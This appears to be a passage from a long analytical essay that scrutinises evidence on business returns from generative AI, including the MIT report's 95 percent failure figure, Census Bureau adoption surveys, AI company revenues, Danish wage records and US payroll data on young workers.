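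The 25 percent is the share of organizations with at least one successful pilot, not the share of pilots that succeeded. Suppose each of the 20 organizations ran five pilots, and the five successful organizations had one success each. Then 5 of 100 pilots would have succeeded, and "95 percent of pilots fail" would be true. The interviewers asked how many pilots each organization had launched since January 2024 and how many of those it now used at scale. The answers would show what share of pilots succeeded, but Challapally and colleagues don't report them. The report therefore doesn't support Wiblin's claim that a quarter of custom AI applications rapidly turn a profit.

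All of these percentages also come from very few organizations. Challapally and colleagues base the chart on "individual interviews", so it probably covers the 52 organizations, or fewer, since they add that sample sizes vary by category. Five percent of 52 is 2.6, so two or three organizations had succeeded, out of about ten that had run a pilot. If three of the ten succeeded, a standard 95 percent confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 7 to 65 percent, even if the ten were a random sample. The appendix mentions confidence intervals, but the report doesn't include any.

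The inference from "5 percent succeeded with task-specific tools" to "95 percent are getting zero return" is even weaker. Forty percent of organizations had implemented general chatbots, so the second claim can be true only if nearly all of them gained nothing from the chatbots. The interviewers asked whether each organization had seen a measurable return from any use of generative AI. Kevin Werbach, a professor at the Wharton business school, argued in a LinkedIn post that if 95 percent of interviewees had reported zero return, one would expect the report to include that result (Werbach (2025), in *MIT Report on Generative AI Deployments Criticized for Lack of Evidence*). He read the report several times and could not work out where the 95 percent came from.

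### What counted as a success

Challapally and colleagues counted a task-specific tool as a success if "users or executives have remarked" that it caused "a marked and sustained productivity and/or P&L impact". They don't define "marked" or "sustained". A P&L (profit and loss) impact is an effect large and traceable enough to appear in a company's revenue or costs.

Estrada changed this test when she wrote that about 5 percent of pilot programs achieve "rapid revenue acceleration". Under the report's definition, a tool that saves time without adding revenue can also count as a success.

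Wiblin considers the bar for success extremely high. A project that breaks even would fail, as would one on course to become profitable the following year. BigDATAwire's *MIT Report Flags 95% GenAI Failure Rate, But Critics Say It Oversimplifies* (2025) similarly objects that modest returns can look like no progress. But in one respect the bar is low, because the definition requires only that someone remarked on an effect. The programmers in METR's trial would have remarked on a time saving that did not exist. Interviewees may also not know about successes in other departments. The count could therefore be too high or too low, by an unknown amount.

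The appendix gives a second definition of success, "deployment beyond pilot phase with measurable KPIs" (key performance indicators, the numbers a company uses to track its results), with the return measured six months after the pilot. A tool could easily meet one definition and not the other. For example, a customer-service chatbot that handles a tracked number of calls each month is in use and has a measurable KPI, even if no executive thinks it has made a marked difference.

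The timing makes the second definition hard to apply. The research ended in June 2025, so only pilots that ended by December 2024 could have their returns measured six months later. Companies with more than $100 million in annual revenue took at least nine months to go from pilot to full implementation, so one that began a pilot in November 2024 would normally still have been working on it when the research ended. Challapally and colleagues acknowledge in the report, but not in its summary, that six months may be too short and that their success rates may therefore be too low.

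The pilots also used models from 2024 and early 2025. Wiblin thinks it would be remarkable if a quarter of projects had paid off with models that weak. That is a fair point about how quickly the figure goes out of date, but two or three successes are too few to be impressive.

### Chatbots the company did not buy

The press mostly covered the failure rate, but the report also describes widespread use of AI that no company had planned. About 40 percent of companies said they had bought an official chatbot subscription. At more than 90 percent of companies, workers said they regularly used personal accounts for work, often without the IT department's knowledge or approval. Challapally and colleagues call this the "shadow AI economy". Many of these workers used a chatbot several times every workday.

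One of them was a lawyer whose firm had spent $50,000 on a contract analysis tool. She found its summaries rigid and wrote her drafts with ChatGPT instead, because she could keep giving it instructions until she got what she needed. The vendor claimed that its tool used the same underlying technology as ChatGPT. If surveyed, her firm might have reported its AI investment as a failure, even though she was using AI to write her drafts.

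The 90 percent is a share of companies, not of workers. A company with 1,000 employees counts towards it even if only the person who answered uses a chatbot. The report's chart mislabels the figure as the share of employees who use chatbots regularly, and the written introduction to Wiblin's episode makes the same mistake. Elsewhere, the report puts the share of knowledge workers who use AI tools personally at just over 40 percent. People who agree to an interview about AI are also probably more likely than their colleagues to use it. Unofficial use was clearly common among the respondents, but finding out how common it was in general would take a better-sampled survey.

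Challapally and colleagues write that unofficial use often brings a better return than formal projects, but give no figures. They also write that chatbots mainly raise individual productivity rather than profits. Wiblin finds this distinction strange. He argues that if every driver at a delivery company gets a faster van, the company should be able to make more money.

Higher productivity on individual tasks can show up in a company's accounts, but it may not. Suppose a chatbot saves an employee two hours a week. The company still pays the same salary, and its revenue rises only if the employee spends those hours on something that customers pay for. The employee may just have an easier week, particularly if the boss doesn't know about the chatbot. The return isn't necessarily zero just because nobody can trace it. According to the report, a vice-president of procurement at a large drug company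 couldn't put a number on the benefit of a tool that merely helps a team work faster.

### Savings on outside contractors

A payment to an outside company is much easier to trace. In the organizations with the best results, AI replaced outsourced customer service and document processing, which saved $2 million to $10 million a year. Spending on outside creative agencies fell by 30 percent, and AI saved $1 million a year on outsourced risk checks for financial services. The authors also found that these organizations identified promising customers 40 percent faster and retained 10 percent more of their existing ones.

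These savings appear in the accounts because the company stops paying an invoice, whereas an employee who works faster still draws a salary. This probably partly explains why Challapally and colleagues found the clearest returns in back-office work such as finance and operations. Companies can see AI's effect more easily there, even if it is no larger than elsewhere.

It is unclear how many organizations achieved such savings. The examples could come from the two or three successful organizations in the interviews, or from company announcements among the 300 public initiatives. They show that large returns were possible by mid-2025, but not that such returns were typical.

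The authors conclude that companies spend too much on AI for sales and too little on AI for the back office. To find out where the money went, they asked executives to divide an imaginary $100 among departments. Estrada reported the results as shares of actual AI budgets. The split may instead reflect what executives would like to buy, or what first came to mind.

### Tools that do not learn

Challapally and colleagues blame the failures on what they call the learning gap. Most of the tools they heard about did not remember earlier work, learn from corrections or adapt to how a company worked. Users complained that they had to explain the background every time and that the tools kept making the same mistakes. The lawyer who preferred ChatGPT for first drafts wouldn't rely on it for sensitive contracts, because it forgot what each client wanted and didn't learn from her edits.

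The authors found the same pattern when they asked users whether they would give work to AI or to a junior colleague. For quick tasks such as emails and summaries, 70 percent preferred AI, but 90 percent preferred the colleague for projects that take several weeks.

This explanation fits METR's trial, where the model's lack of unwritten knowledge about the projects was one of the likely reasons for the slowdown. Two very different kinds of study point to the same weakness, though the evidence in both comes largely from users' own accounts.

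The report's claim that model quality is not the problem has less support. The authors asked people at the 52 organizations how often they ran into various obstacles, and concerns about the quality of the model's output ranked second, behind unwillingness to adopt new tools. Challapally and colleagues reason that quality can't be the obstacle, because the same people were happy with ChatGPT, which often runs on similar models. The surrounding software may have been at fault, as they argue, but users can be satisfied with a model for emails and still find it too unreliable for contracts. BigDATAwire points out that the authors blame both how companies use the tools and the tools' inability to learn, and never resolve the ambiguity.

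Wiblin infers from the first-place ranking of "unwillingness to adopt new tools" that most pilots weren't going badly, but that doesn't follow either. Employees may refuse a tool because they dislike change or because it doesn't work. The scores also measure only how often people met each obstacle, not how much harm it did.

### Figures that disagree with each other

The report has several inconsistencies that an editor or an outside reviewer would probably have caught.

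| Subject | One passage | Another passage |
|---|---|---|
| Industries with real change | 2 of 8 | 2 of 9 |
| Share of AI spending for sales and marketing | About 50% | About 70% |
| Who the 90% are | Companies where workers use personal AI tools | Employees who use chatbots |
| How often custom tools reach use | 5% | 33% if built in-house, 67% if built with a partner |
| Meaning of success | Someone remarked on a marked effect | Deployed, with measurable indicators |

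The number of industries matters least, since a table in the report lists eight and the ninth may be a mistake. The spending figures matter more because Challapally and colleagues base advice to companies on them.

The deployment rates are the hardest to reconcile. If a third of in-house tools and two thirds of tools built with outside partners reach deployment, the combined rate must lie between 33 and 67 percent, so it can't be 5 percent, or even 25. Perhaps deployment in one passage means only that people use the tool, while the 5 percent figure also requires a marked effect. Or the 67 percent may cover only a select group, since the authors describe those tools as customized and able to learn. A table in the report confusingly labels nearly the same numbers, 66 and 33 percent, as shares of deployments, and they add up to almost 100, as shares of a total would.

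Readers concluded from the report's numbers that companies should buy AI tools rather than build them. Estrada wrote that in-house projects succeed only one-third as often as purchased ones, but the reported success rates are 33 and 67 percent, so the in-house rate is about half the purchased rate. The report's authors warn that companies with outside partners may differ in other ways, such as technical skill or experience in buying software, and that the correlation doesn't prove that partnerships cause success. *ИИ принёс бизнесу меньше денег, чем ожидали* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, includes this warning and says that the 95 percent applies only to the organizations studied.

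Some of the criticism of the report is also mistaken. Raynovich complains that one chart gives the energy industry a score of zero, which he takes to mean that AI has brought energy companies no returns. The score measures how much AI has disrupted an industry, for example through new business models or shifts in market share. Oil companies could save millions with AI and their industry could still score zero. Raynovich also cites his own firm's database of more than 130 companies that report gains from AI. He admits that he collected successes, so the database can show that returns exist but not how often companies get them.

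### What the authors were developing

Challapally and colleagues recommend agentic AI, meaning agents that remember earlier work and learn from feedback. They name three frameworks that would let such systems work together: Anthropic's Model Context Protocol, the Agent-to-Agent protocol that Google started, and their own project, NANDA. They also warn companies that the time to choose a supplier is running out, because within about 18 months many will have made commitments that are nearly impossible to undo.

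Wiblin says all four authors had some connection to NANDA and were developing or selling agent technology. Professor Ramesh Raskar's MIT Media Lab staff page lists a paper on using a NANDA index to connect AI agents across the internet. The report has no conflict-of-interest statement. Its acknowledgments explain what NANDA builds, so a reader who got to page 23 could have worked out the connection, but few people who saw the headline read that far.

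An interest in the conclusion does not make it false, and people who work on agents may do so because they noticed the learning gap first. The lack of evidence for the recommended remedy is a bigger problem. Challapally and colleagues mention early experiments with agents in customer service, finance and sales, but they don't report how often these succeeded. If the 5 percent figure shows that ordinary tools fail, readers need the same figure for agents to conclude that agents do better. A commenter under Werbach's post complained that the authors base the whole argument on little more than one interviewee's remark.

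A commercial interest in selling agents also doesn't fully explain the 95 percent figure. People who sell agents gain if companies are dissatisfied with their current tools, but not if companies lose faith in AI altogether. Fortune (2025) observed that investors treated the report as an indictment of AI as a whole, which was not quite what the authors had written.

### No data and no revision

When Estrada's article appeared, hardly anyone could check it because the project's website had a form instead of the report. Werbach filled in the form, received nothing, and eventually found a copy attached to someone else's LinkedIn post. In *Why to be Skeptical of the MIT Report Headlines*, Sanders describes the same experience with the form and recalls that academics were still asking for a copy days later. By then the claim had begun to change. *Beware the AI Experimentation Trap*, an article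 listed by the business school INSEAD, presented it as a finding about 95 percent of generative AI investments rather than organizations.

Werbach called on Project NANDA to release its full data or retract the report. He thought the authors had probably done their best without understanding academic standards or how people would interpret their conclusions. He also stressed that the report's weakness was not evidence that AI projects succeed, and that there were good reasons to wonder whether the returns justified the investment.

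The authors do not appear to have published a reply, the data or a revised version. MIT has distanced itself from the report without withdrawing it. Tod Machover, the Media Lab's faculty director, called it "a preliminary, non-peer-reviewed piece". Kimberly Allen, MIT's head of media relations, confirmed in December 2025 that MIT investigators had taken part, and wrote that as far as MIT knew, nobody had submitted the work for peer review.

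Nobody outside Project NANDA can check the 95 percent figure against published data the way Lijo could check METR's 19 percent. Even so, a January commentary in Fortune (2026) again cited the MIT research for the claim that roughly 95 percent of AI pilots had shown no tangible financial impact.

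## Surveys of business adoption and returns

The claim that 95 percent of organizations got no return from AI came from a small, non-random sample. Far larger surveys exist, but many cover only whether firms use AI, and fewer cover the returns. Reported adoption rates for 2025 range from 18 to 88 percent.

### Three versions of one question

The Business Trends and Outlook Survey is the broadest source on American firms. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology* (2026), the bureau draws a new sample of about 1.2 million businesses every year and splits it into six panels of about 200,000. It contacts one panel every two weeks, so each business receives the survey every 12 weeks. The sample covers businesses with employees in most industries, but not farms or government.

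Answering the survey is voluntary. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve note (Allen 2026), reports that about 20,000 businesses replied to each round in late 2025, or one in ten of those invited. The bureau weights the replies to correct for differences in response by state, industry and size, but firms that ignore the invitation may also differ in ways it can't correct for. Each firm counts once, whatever its size, and about 57 percent of American firms have fewer than five employees.

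Since September 2023, the bureau has asked businesses whether they had used AI in the previous two weeks. It has changed the rest of the question twice.

| Wording | First result | Last result |
|---|---|---|
| AI "in producing goods or services" | 3.7% (September 2023) | about 10% (September 2025) |
| AI "in any of its business functions" | 17.3% (November 2025) | 24.6% (early October 2026) |
| "Super Intelligence" in any business function | 24.2% (late October 2026) | – |

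The think tank EIG gives the figures for September and November 2025, and Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* gives the one for early October 2026. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports a share of 19.8 percent in early May 2026. Poets&Quants for Undergrads' *TIME's 2026 Best Colleges Ranking* cites an analysis by the office-rental company WeWork that found the share was 21.7 percent by July.

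Joining the first two series creates a false jump in AI use, from 10 to 17 percent in about two months, after a rise from 4.6 to 10 percent over some 20 months. Most of the extra firms already used AI for something other than production. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) cites a European survey that asks about both kinds of use, in which 35 percent of firms with AI use it for marketing and sales but only 21 percent for production. Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* adds that a software company might be unsure whether it produces "goods" at all.

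The old figures can't be made comparable with the new ones by multiplying them by a fixed factor, because the right factor depends on the industry. When the wording changed, reported use rose by 47 percent in professional services and by 159 percent in manufacturing. A factor based on European data is even less accurate. Firms there are on average five times as likely to use AI for any purpose as for production, and the St. Louis Fed economists calculate that this pattern would put American use at about 45 percent in October 2025, compared with 17 percent measured using the new question. A government shutdown also stopped the survey for six weeks just before the change, so data are missing for the period when an analyst would want to compare the two wordings.

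The third version resulted from an executive order that tells federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence". *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) reports that the questionnaire uses the new term, with a note that it was formerly called AI. *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* (IBTimes UK) reports that in the first results, the share answering "do not know" rose from 9.6 to 13.9 percent, while the share answering "yes" fell from 24.6 to 24.2 percent. Nobody has established that the new name caused the rise in "do not know" answers. Among firms that gave a definite answer, the share using AI rose slightly, from 27.2 to 28.1 percent, so the small fall in "yes" answers is poor evidence that firms were giving up AI.

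### A two-point fall among large firms

A chart that the investment firm Apollo made from this survey circulated widely in September 2025, soon after the MIT report. It plotted AI use by firm size, and Apollo concluded in *AI Adoption Rate Trending Down for Large Companies* that use was declining among companies with more than 250 employees. Three months earlier, in *More companies are using AI* (2025), Apollo had read the same survey more optimistically and said that productivity gains were coming.

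The fall was from about 14 percent in July to 12 percent in August. Few large firms answer the survey. Allen reports that firms with at least 250 employees made up 2.2 percent of the replies in late 2025, or about 440 per survey. If 13 percent of such firms use AI, the standard error of a single result is

√(0.13 × 0.87 ÷ 440) ≈ 0.016

or 1.6 percentage points. A 95 percent interval then extends about three points in each direction, so two surveys in a row could easily differ by more than Apollo's whole decline.

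Apollo had reduced this noise by averaging six surveys at a time, which brings the number of replies to about 2,640. By the same calculation, two separate averages have to differ by about 1.8 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. The fall was slightly larger than that, which is some evidence that it was real. But the chart has a line for each of seven firm sizes, which makes it more likely that at least one would dip by chance. The calculation also ignores the survey's weighting, which probably adds some noise.

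Another possible cause, which few people seem to have noticed, is that the Census Bureau replaced its entire sample on July 14, 2025, just as the line turned down. From then on, a growing share of the answers in Apollo's average came from the new sample. When the bureau corrects for firms that don't reply, it also puts all businesses with 20 or more employees into one group, so it would not correct for a change in which very large firms answered. Part of the fall may therefore come from differences between the old and new samples.

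By contrast, Liberty Street Economics' *Are Businesses Scaling Back Hiring Due to AI?* (2025) reports that the New York Fed surveyed businesses in its region in August 2025 and found a notable increase in AI use over the previous year. When Willison updated Apollo's chart a year later, it showed AI use among large firms at around 30 percent in February 2026 and 40.7 percent in October, both under the broader wording. Use had also risen in every other size group. Because the question had changed, these figures can't settle whether large firms cut back in the summer of 2025, but they do rule out the long decline that many readers thought the chart signaled.

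### From 18 to 88 percent

Other surveys found far more AI use than the Census Bureau did.

| Survey | What the percentage counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau, December 2025 | Firms | 18% |
| Census Bureau, November 2025 to January 2026 | Firms, weighted by number of employees | 32% |
| Real-Time Population Survey, November 2025 | Workers who use generative AI for their job | 41% |
| Atlanta Fed executive survey, November 2025 | Firms, weighted by number of employees | 78% |
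| Goldman Sachs, August 2026 | Small businesses that went through its training program | 86% |
| McKinsey, 2025 | Organizations | 88% |

Weighting by employees raises the adoption rate because large firms are more likely to use AI. For example, if there are 99 firms with 10 workers each and one with 990, and the large firm and 17 of the small ones use AI, then 18 percent of firms use it, but those firms employ 59 percent of workers. The first figure is better for measuring how many businesses have adopted AI, and the second for measuring how many people work at one that has.

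Surveys of workers count only the people who use AI themselves. If 100 of a company's 1,000 employees use a chatbot, an employee-weighted survey of firms counts all 1,000, while a survey of workers counts 100. The economists Bick, Blandin and Deming run the Real-Time Population Survey, which usually gets 5,000 to 6,000 responses. It found that 41 percent of workers used generative AI at work in November 2025, up from 31 percent a year before, but only 12 percent had used it every day in the previous week.

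Allen thinks the gaps are probably due mainly to differences in who is counted and in the mix of large and small firms. But these differences seem to explain only a small part of the gap between 18 and 78 percent. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) weighted the Census Bureau's own data by employment and got 32 percent, which closes 14 points of the gap and leaves 46. Counting each firm in the Atlanta Fed's sample once lowers the share only from 78 to 69 percent.

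Most of the rest probably comes from how the questions are worded and who answers them. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) combines the Atlanta Fed's survey with similar ones from Britain, Germany and Australia, covering nearly 6,000 firms. Executives picked the technologies their firm was using from a list that included robotics, autonomous vehicles and data processing with machine learning. The list may remind an executive of a machine-learning tool that wouldn't come to mind with the Census Bureau's single question. When only text generation with language models counts, the American figure drops from 78 to 54 percent.

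The respondents also differ. The central banks recruit executives by telephone, confirm who they are and pay them nothing, so the answers come from people who should know what their firm does. In the Census Bureau's survey, about one in ten respondents answered "do not know". But Allen suggests that senior leaders may feel pressure to report AI use because it looks efficient. Neither survey is clearly more accurate. A firm where somebody drafts an email with ChatGPT once a month could truthfully answer yes to the Atlanta Fed and no to the Census Bureau, which asks only about the last two weeks.

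Yotzov and colleagues also cite McKinsey's figure of 88 percent, which counts organizations that use AI in at least one business function. That is nearly the same wording as the Census Bureau's second version, so wording can't explain much of the gap. Most likely, McKinsey's respondents came from a very different set of organizations.

Goldman Sachs surveyed 2,473 graduates of its own program for small-business owners and found that 86 percent used AI, according to The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026). The Census Bureau found that between 21 and 24 percent of firms in every size class below 50 employees used AI in October 2026. The Goldman Sachs sample is clearly self-selected, and people who sign up for a bank's business course are probably keener than most to try a new tool.

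Even the high adoption figures are a poor measure of how much firms rely on AI. Executives in the four-country survey used it for an average of 1.5 hours a week. Bonney and colleagues found that 57 percent of the firms with AI used it in three or fewer business functions. In Goldman Sachs' survey, only 18 percent of AI users had fully integrated it into their core operations.

### What firms report about returns

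Yotzov and colleagues asked the executives how AI had affected their firm's productivity, defined as sales per employee, over the past three years. Eighty-nine percent reported no effect. About the same share reported no effect on employment.

As with the MIT report's 95 percent, the result depends on which firms are counted. Only 69 percent of these firms used AI. If the 11 percent that reported an effect were all users, then about 16 percent of users reported an effect and the other 84 percent saw no change, which is still disappointing.

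The three-year window also reaches back to when ChatGPT was new. And a useful tool may have too small an effect for executives to notice. Yotzov and colleagues found that American employees used AI for about 1.8 hours a week. If a worker got a third more done in those hours, the gain would be worth 0.6 hours, or 1.5 percent of a 40-hour week. Prices, orders and staff turnover can easily move a firm's sales per employee by more than that. Executives could therefore see no effect even if AI saved workers as much time as it did in some of the programming trials.

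The same executives were more hopeful about the next three years and expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent on average, against the 0.29 percent they attributed to it so far. They had answered in broad categories, which Yotzov and colleagues turned into numbers. A gain of less than 5 percent counted as 2.5, and a larger one as 7.5. Twenty-five percent of firms expected a small gain and 12 percent a large one:

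0.25 × 2.5 + 0.12 × 7.5 ≈ 1.5

Including the few firms that expected a loss lowers the average to 1.4 percent. More than half of that average comes from the optimistic 12 percent of firms, and it assumes that their typical gain is 7.5 percent. If their typical gain were 10 percent, the average would be about 1.7 percent.

Yotzov and colleagues trust the forecast partly because executives in these panels have predicted their own sales and employment well. Firms also seem to predict their own use of AI well. At the end of 2025, about 21 percent told the Census Bureau that they expected to be using it within six months, and 21.7 percent were using it by July. But while firms can look up their sales, they don't record how much of those sales came from AI. METR's programmers couldn't tell whether AI had saved them time on their own tasks. Judging its effect on a whole company is harder, so the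 1.4 percent forecast is better evidence of what managers hope for than of what will happen.

McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, reported that 37 percent of organizations saw any effect of AI on their earnings before interest and taxes, the same share as a year earlier. Over that year, the share of companies with more than $1 billion in revenue that were scaling up AI agents rose from 27 to 40 percent. Wider use had therefore not yet increased the share of organizations that saw AI affect their profits. This doesn't mean that the agents earned nothing, because the two figures cover different groups (most organizations have less than $1 billion in revenue), and a firm's yes-or-no answer about "any" effect would stay the same if a small gain became a large one. Agents that a firm introduced in the spring may also have cost more than they saved by August.

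A Wharton study from October 2025 reported more favorable results than McKinsey's, and surveys that ask for an overall judgment of AI are more favorable still. Bank of America found that 94 percent of business owners who used AI thought it had helped in at least one way over the past year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Bank of America Report* (2026). A restaurant owner who likes a chatbot's menu descriptions could agree that AI had helped and still report no effect on sales per employee.

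A survey of small and medium-sized businesses in PYMNTS's *New Data Shows Small Businesses Use AI to Grow Without Hiring* falls between these extremes. Forty-four percent called AI's financial impact mostly or completely positive, 22 percent saw as much harm as good, 7.5 percent called it mostly or completely negative, and 27 percent saw no impact so far. Sixty-eight percent of frequent AI users increased their revenue in 2025, compared with 37 percent of those who rarely or never used it. PYMNTS warns that this doesn't prove AI was the cause. A business that is already growing has more work to give AI and more money to spend on it.

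Several of the organizations behind these figures sell products or services to businesses. McKinsey advises large companies on adopting AI, so it benefits if they believe that AI is spreading fast and that they need help to profit from it, and its results give that impression. Ramp, which argued that the Census Bureau was undercounting, sells payment cards and expense software. Kent Applied sells AI services to health care providers. Bank of America and Goldman Sachs want small firms as customers, and Goldman Sachs' survey also advertises its training program. These interests don't make the figures false, and McKinsey's flat 37 percent does little to promote its services. But the least favorable productivity result comes from researchers who worked with central banks, which don't sell AI products or advice.

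### What customers pay

Payments to AI companies are a useful check on all these survey answers because they don't depend on the wording of a question. Anthropic's revenue rose fivefold between January and August 2025, in the months before Apollo's chart appeared, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Comments on Revision to the Annual Integrated Economic Survey*. OpenAI's annualized revenue rose from $6 billion in 2024 to more than $20 billion in 2025, as Sherwood News (2026) reported in *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says*.

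The figures for 2026 are larger and less certain. Citing one source, Reuters (2026) put Anthropic's revenue run rate above $65 billion at the end of July in *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says*. For OpenAI, The Business Times (2026) reported more than $40 billion in August in *ChatGPT maker OpenAI's revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO*. *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (Axios, 2026) cited unnamed sources at the end of September. An increase of nearly $30 billion in under seven weeks would be extraordinary, so the two OpenAI reports may not measure the same thing.

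These numbers come from a finance chief's statement, a company's own report and what unnamed people told journalists, not from audited accounts. Annualized revenue is the revenue from a recent period, often a month, scaled up to a full year. For a fast-growing company, it is much higher than the revenue actually taken in over the past year. If monthly revenue climbs steadily from $1 billion in January to $5 billion in December, annualized revenue at the end of the year is $60 billion, but the company has taken in only $36 billion.

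Even allowing for large errors, customers were paying several times as much for AI as they had a year or two before. That would be unlikely if businesses had tried AI, found it useless and given up. It fits the Census Bureau's rising series much better than it fits Apollo's dip.

AI revenue can grow far faster than the number of firms using AI. In the year to September 2025, the AI adoption rate measured by the Census Bureau rose by 68 percent, while Anthropic's revenue rose fivefold in eight months. Much of the new revenue must have come from customers who already used AI and started using more, or from buyers outside the survey, such as consumers and foreign companies. Small firms probably contributed little. Of the AI users in Goldman Sachs' survey, 73 percent used free tools or spent less than $100 a month, according to The Tribune's *AI adoption rises sharply among US small businesses*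 (2026). By contrast, the software company that He and colleagues studied was spending $856 a month per developer on Claude Code by April 2026.

That company's spending on AI had grown far faster than its developers' output, which also shows why spending is weak evidence of benefit. A firm that pays for AI presumably expects it to be worth the price, but the firm can be wrong, as most of METR's programmers were. Renewals after a year or two of use would be stronger evidence than rapid growth, since much of the growth comes from purchases that buyers haven't had time to evaluate.

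Allen raises the possibility that heavy use in a few fields, such as software engineering, would be enough to justify the investment in AI. In that case, AI companies could prosper for years while most executives still reported no effect on their own firms.

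## Employment records and national productivity figures

Executives can overlook a small effect of AI on their firm, and the programmers in METR's study misjudged its effect on their own work. Payroll and tax records measure pay, hours and jobs without relying on anyone's impression of AI, but they don't measure how much people get done.

### Danish pay and hours

Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, linked workers' survey answers about AI chatbots to official Danish records of their pay and hours. Their March 2026 revision is titled *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*.

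The national statistics office invited 115,000 workers to take part in late 2023 and again in late 2024, and about 25,000 responded each time. All worked in one of 11 occupations where chatbots should be especially useful, including accounting, journalism, software development and teaching. The records contain their monthly pay, hours and occupation up to December 2024, two years after ChatGPT launched.

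Chatbots were already common in these jobs. Even where employers did nothing to promote them, 41 percent of workers had used one at work. Where employers encouraged their use, provided a chatbot and offered training, 93 percent had used one, and 19 percent of workers said they saved more than an hour a day. But the average reported saving was only 3 percent of working time, or a little over an hour in a full-time week.

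Chatbot users whose employers encouraged chatbot use earned about 9 percent more than similar workers who had neither used a chatbot nor been encouraged to, but the gap was as large before ChatGPT existed. Humlum and Vestergaard therefore used difference-in-differences, comparing changes in pay since November 2022 instead of pay levels, much as He and colleagues did with developers' output.

If a user's monthly pay rises from 109 to 115.5 and a non-user's from 100 to 106, both got a 6 percent raise. The user still earns 9 percent more, but the estimated effect of the chatbot is zero. The method assumes that the two groups' pay would have grown at the same rate without chatbots.

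The estimated effects on pay and hours were close to zero, and the confidence intervals rule out average effects larger than 2 percent. The 2025 version gave a tighter limit of 1 percent. Workers who used chatbots daily, or who reported saving more than an hour a day, did no better than the rest. None of the 11 occupations showed a clear effect, though the estimates for individual occupations are imprecise.

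Pay is an indirect measure of productivity. If the reported 3 percent time saving was real and employers had passed its full value on to workers, pay would have risen by about 3 percent, which the data rule out. They don't rule out the 1.5 percent rise that would have followed if employers had passed on half. Recorded hours needn't change either, because 85 percent of users said they spent the time they saved on other tasks. Some of those tasks exist only because of AI. Teachers, for example, now check whether a chatbot wrote their students' homework, and 10 percent of the teachers who had never used a chatbot reported extra work because of AI.

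The comparison also cannot detect effects that are the same for users and non-users. If AI had lowered pay equally for everyone in customer support, the difference between the two groups would still be zero. Humlum and Vestergaard checked for such effects and found that the 11 occupations' share of all Danish hours and earnings had stayed at about 20 percent, so a large general effect by the end of 2024 is unlikely. The records end before coding agents came into wide use, so they provide little evidence about the tools of 2026.

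Occupational switching was the one outcome that did change. By December 2024, chatbot users were more likely than non-users to have moved to a new occupation, and the earnings of those who moved grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed Danes. Chatbots may have helped them learn the new job. But people often change jobs for better pay, and newcomers have more questions to ask a chatbot, so the move may have led to the chatbot use.

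### The gap for workers aged 22 to 25

American payroll records cover a longer period and suggest that young workers may be losing out. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses data from ADP, which runs payrolls for other firms. The study first appeared in August 2025, and the August 2026 revision covers 3.5 million to 5 million full-time workers a month at firms continuously in the data from January 2021 to June 2026.

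They divided occupations into fifths by their exposure to AI, meaning how far a language model could help with or take over the tasks involved. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two most exposed fifths fell by 11 percent between November 2022 and June 2026. In the other three fifths it grew by 10 percent. The headline figure compares the two:

0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81

Employment of young people in jobs exposed to AI was 19 percent lower than it would have been if it had grown as fast as in less exposed jobs. Only 11 of those points are an actual fall in employment. Growth in less exposed jobs offset most of that fall, so total employment in this age group fell by 1.9 percent. Older workers show no comparable gap, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues find no sign of widespread job losses across the economy.

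By the same calculation, the gap was 15 percent in July 2025. Early versions of the study reported 13 and then 16 percent using a different method, so the rise from 13 to 19 percent overstates how much the gap has grown.

The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people for exposed jobs. Departures, including layoffs, became rarer in both exposed and less exposed jobs. Employment of young workers fell most in occupations where people have Anthropic's Claude do tasks for them, and was flat or rising where people mostly use it as an aid. This difference is the study's best evidence that AI is involved, because a general slowdown in office work would not obviously produce it.

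Unemployment figures look less worrying. *The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings* (2025) found that earnings rose in exposed American occupations, with little or no effect on unemployment. Wu (September 2026) found no spike in unemployment among recent graduates. These results are compatible with the payroll gap. A graduate who wanted to be a programmer but becomes a sales assistant is employed, and one who goes back to university isn't looking for work, so neither counts as unemployed.

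### Interest rates, remote work and education

The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared, and technology firms had hired heavily during the pandemic. Either could have reduced hiring of young office workers even without AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found much the same pattern when they left out technology firms or computer occupations. To test several other explanations, they adjusted a comparison between the fifths of occupations most and least exposed to AI, using firms with records back to 2018. The intervals below are calculated from their standard errors.

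| Adjusted for | Gap in employment growth, ages 22–25 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −18 points | −25 to −11 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18 points | −26 to −10 |
| Remote work | −15 points | −24 to −6 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9 points | −19 to +1 |
| All three | −8 points | −19 to +3 |

Adjusting for interest rates barely changes the gap, although the measure of sensitivity to rates comes from data before 2020 and may fit office jobs poorly. Adjusting for education halves it. Employers may have become less keen on new graduates because students lost a good deal of teaching during the pandemic. But AI may also be best at what people learn from textbooks, in which case adjusting for education removes part of AI's effect from the estimate. Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat the figures with and without this adjustment as the ends of a range, which is fair, since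 the data don't distinguish between the two explanations.

Exposed jobs also had a different employment trend before ChatGPT. Early in the pandemic, young people's employment in them rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed jobs, and it has since fallen by about 30. Roughly the first 13 points of the fall reversed that rise. The remaining 17 came after exposed jobs had returned to their earlier relative position in late 2022, so a return to normal can't explain them.

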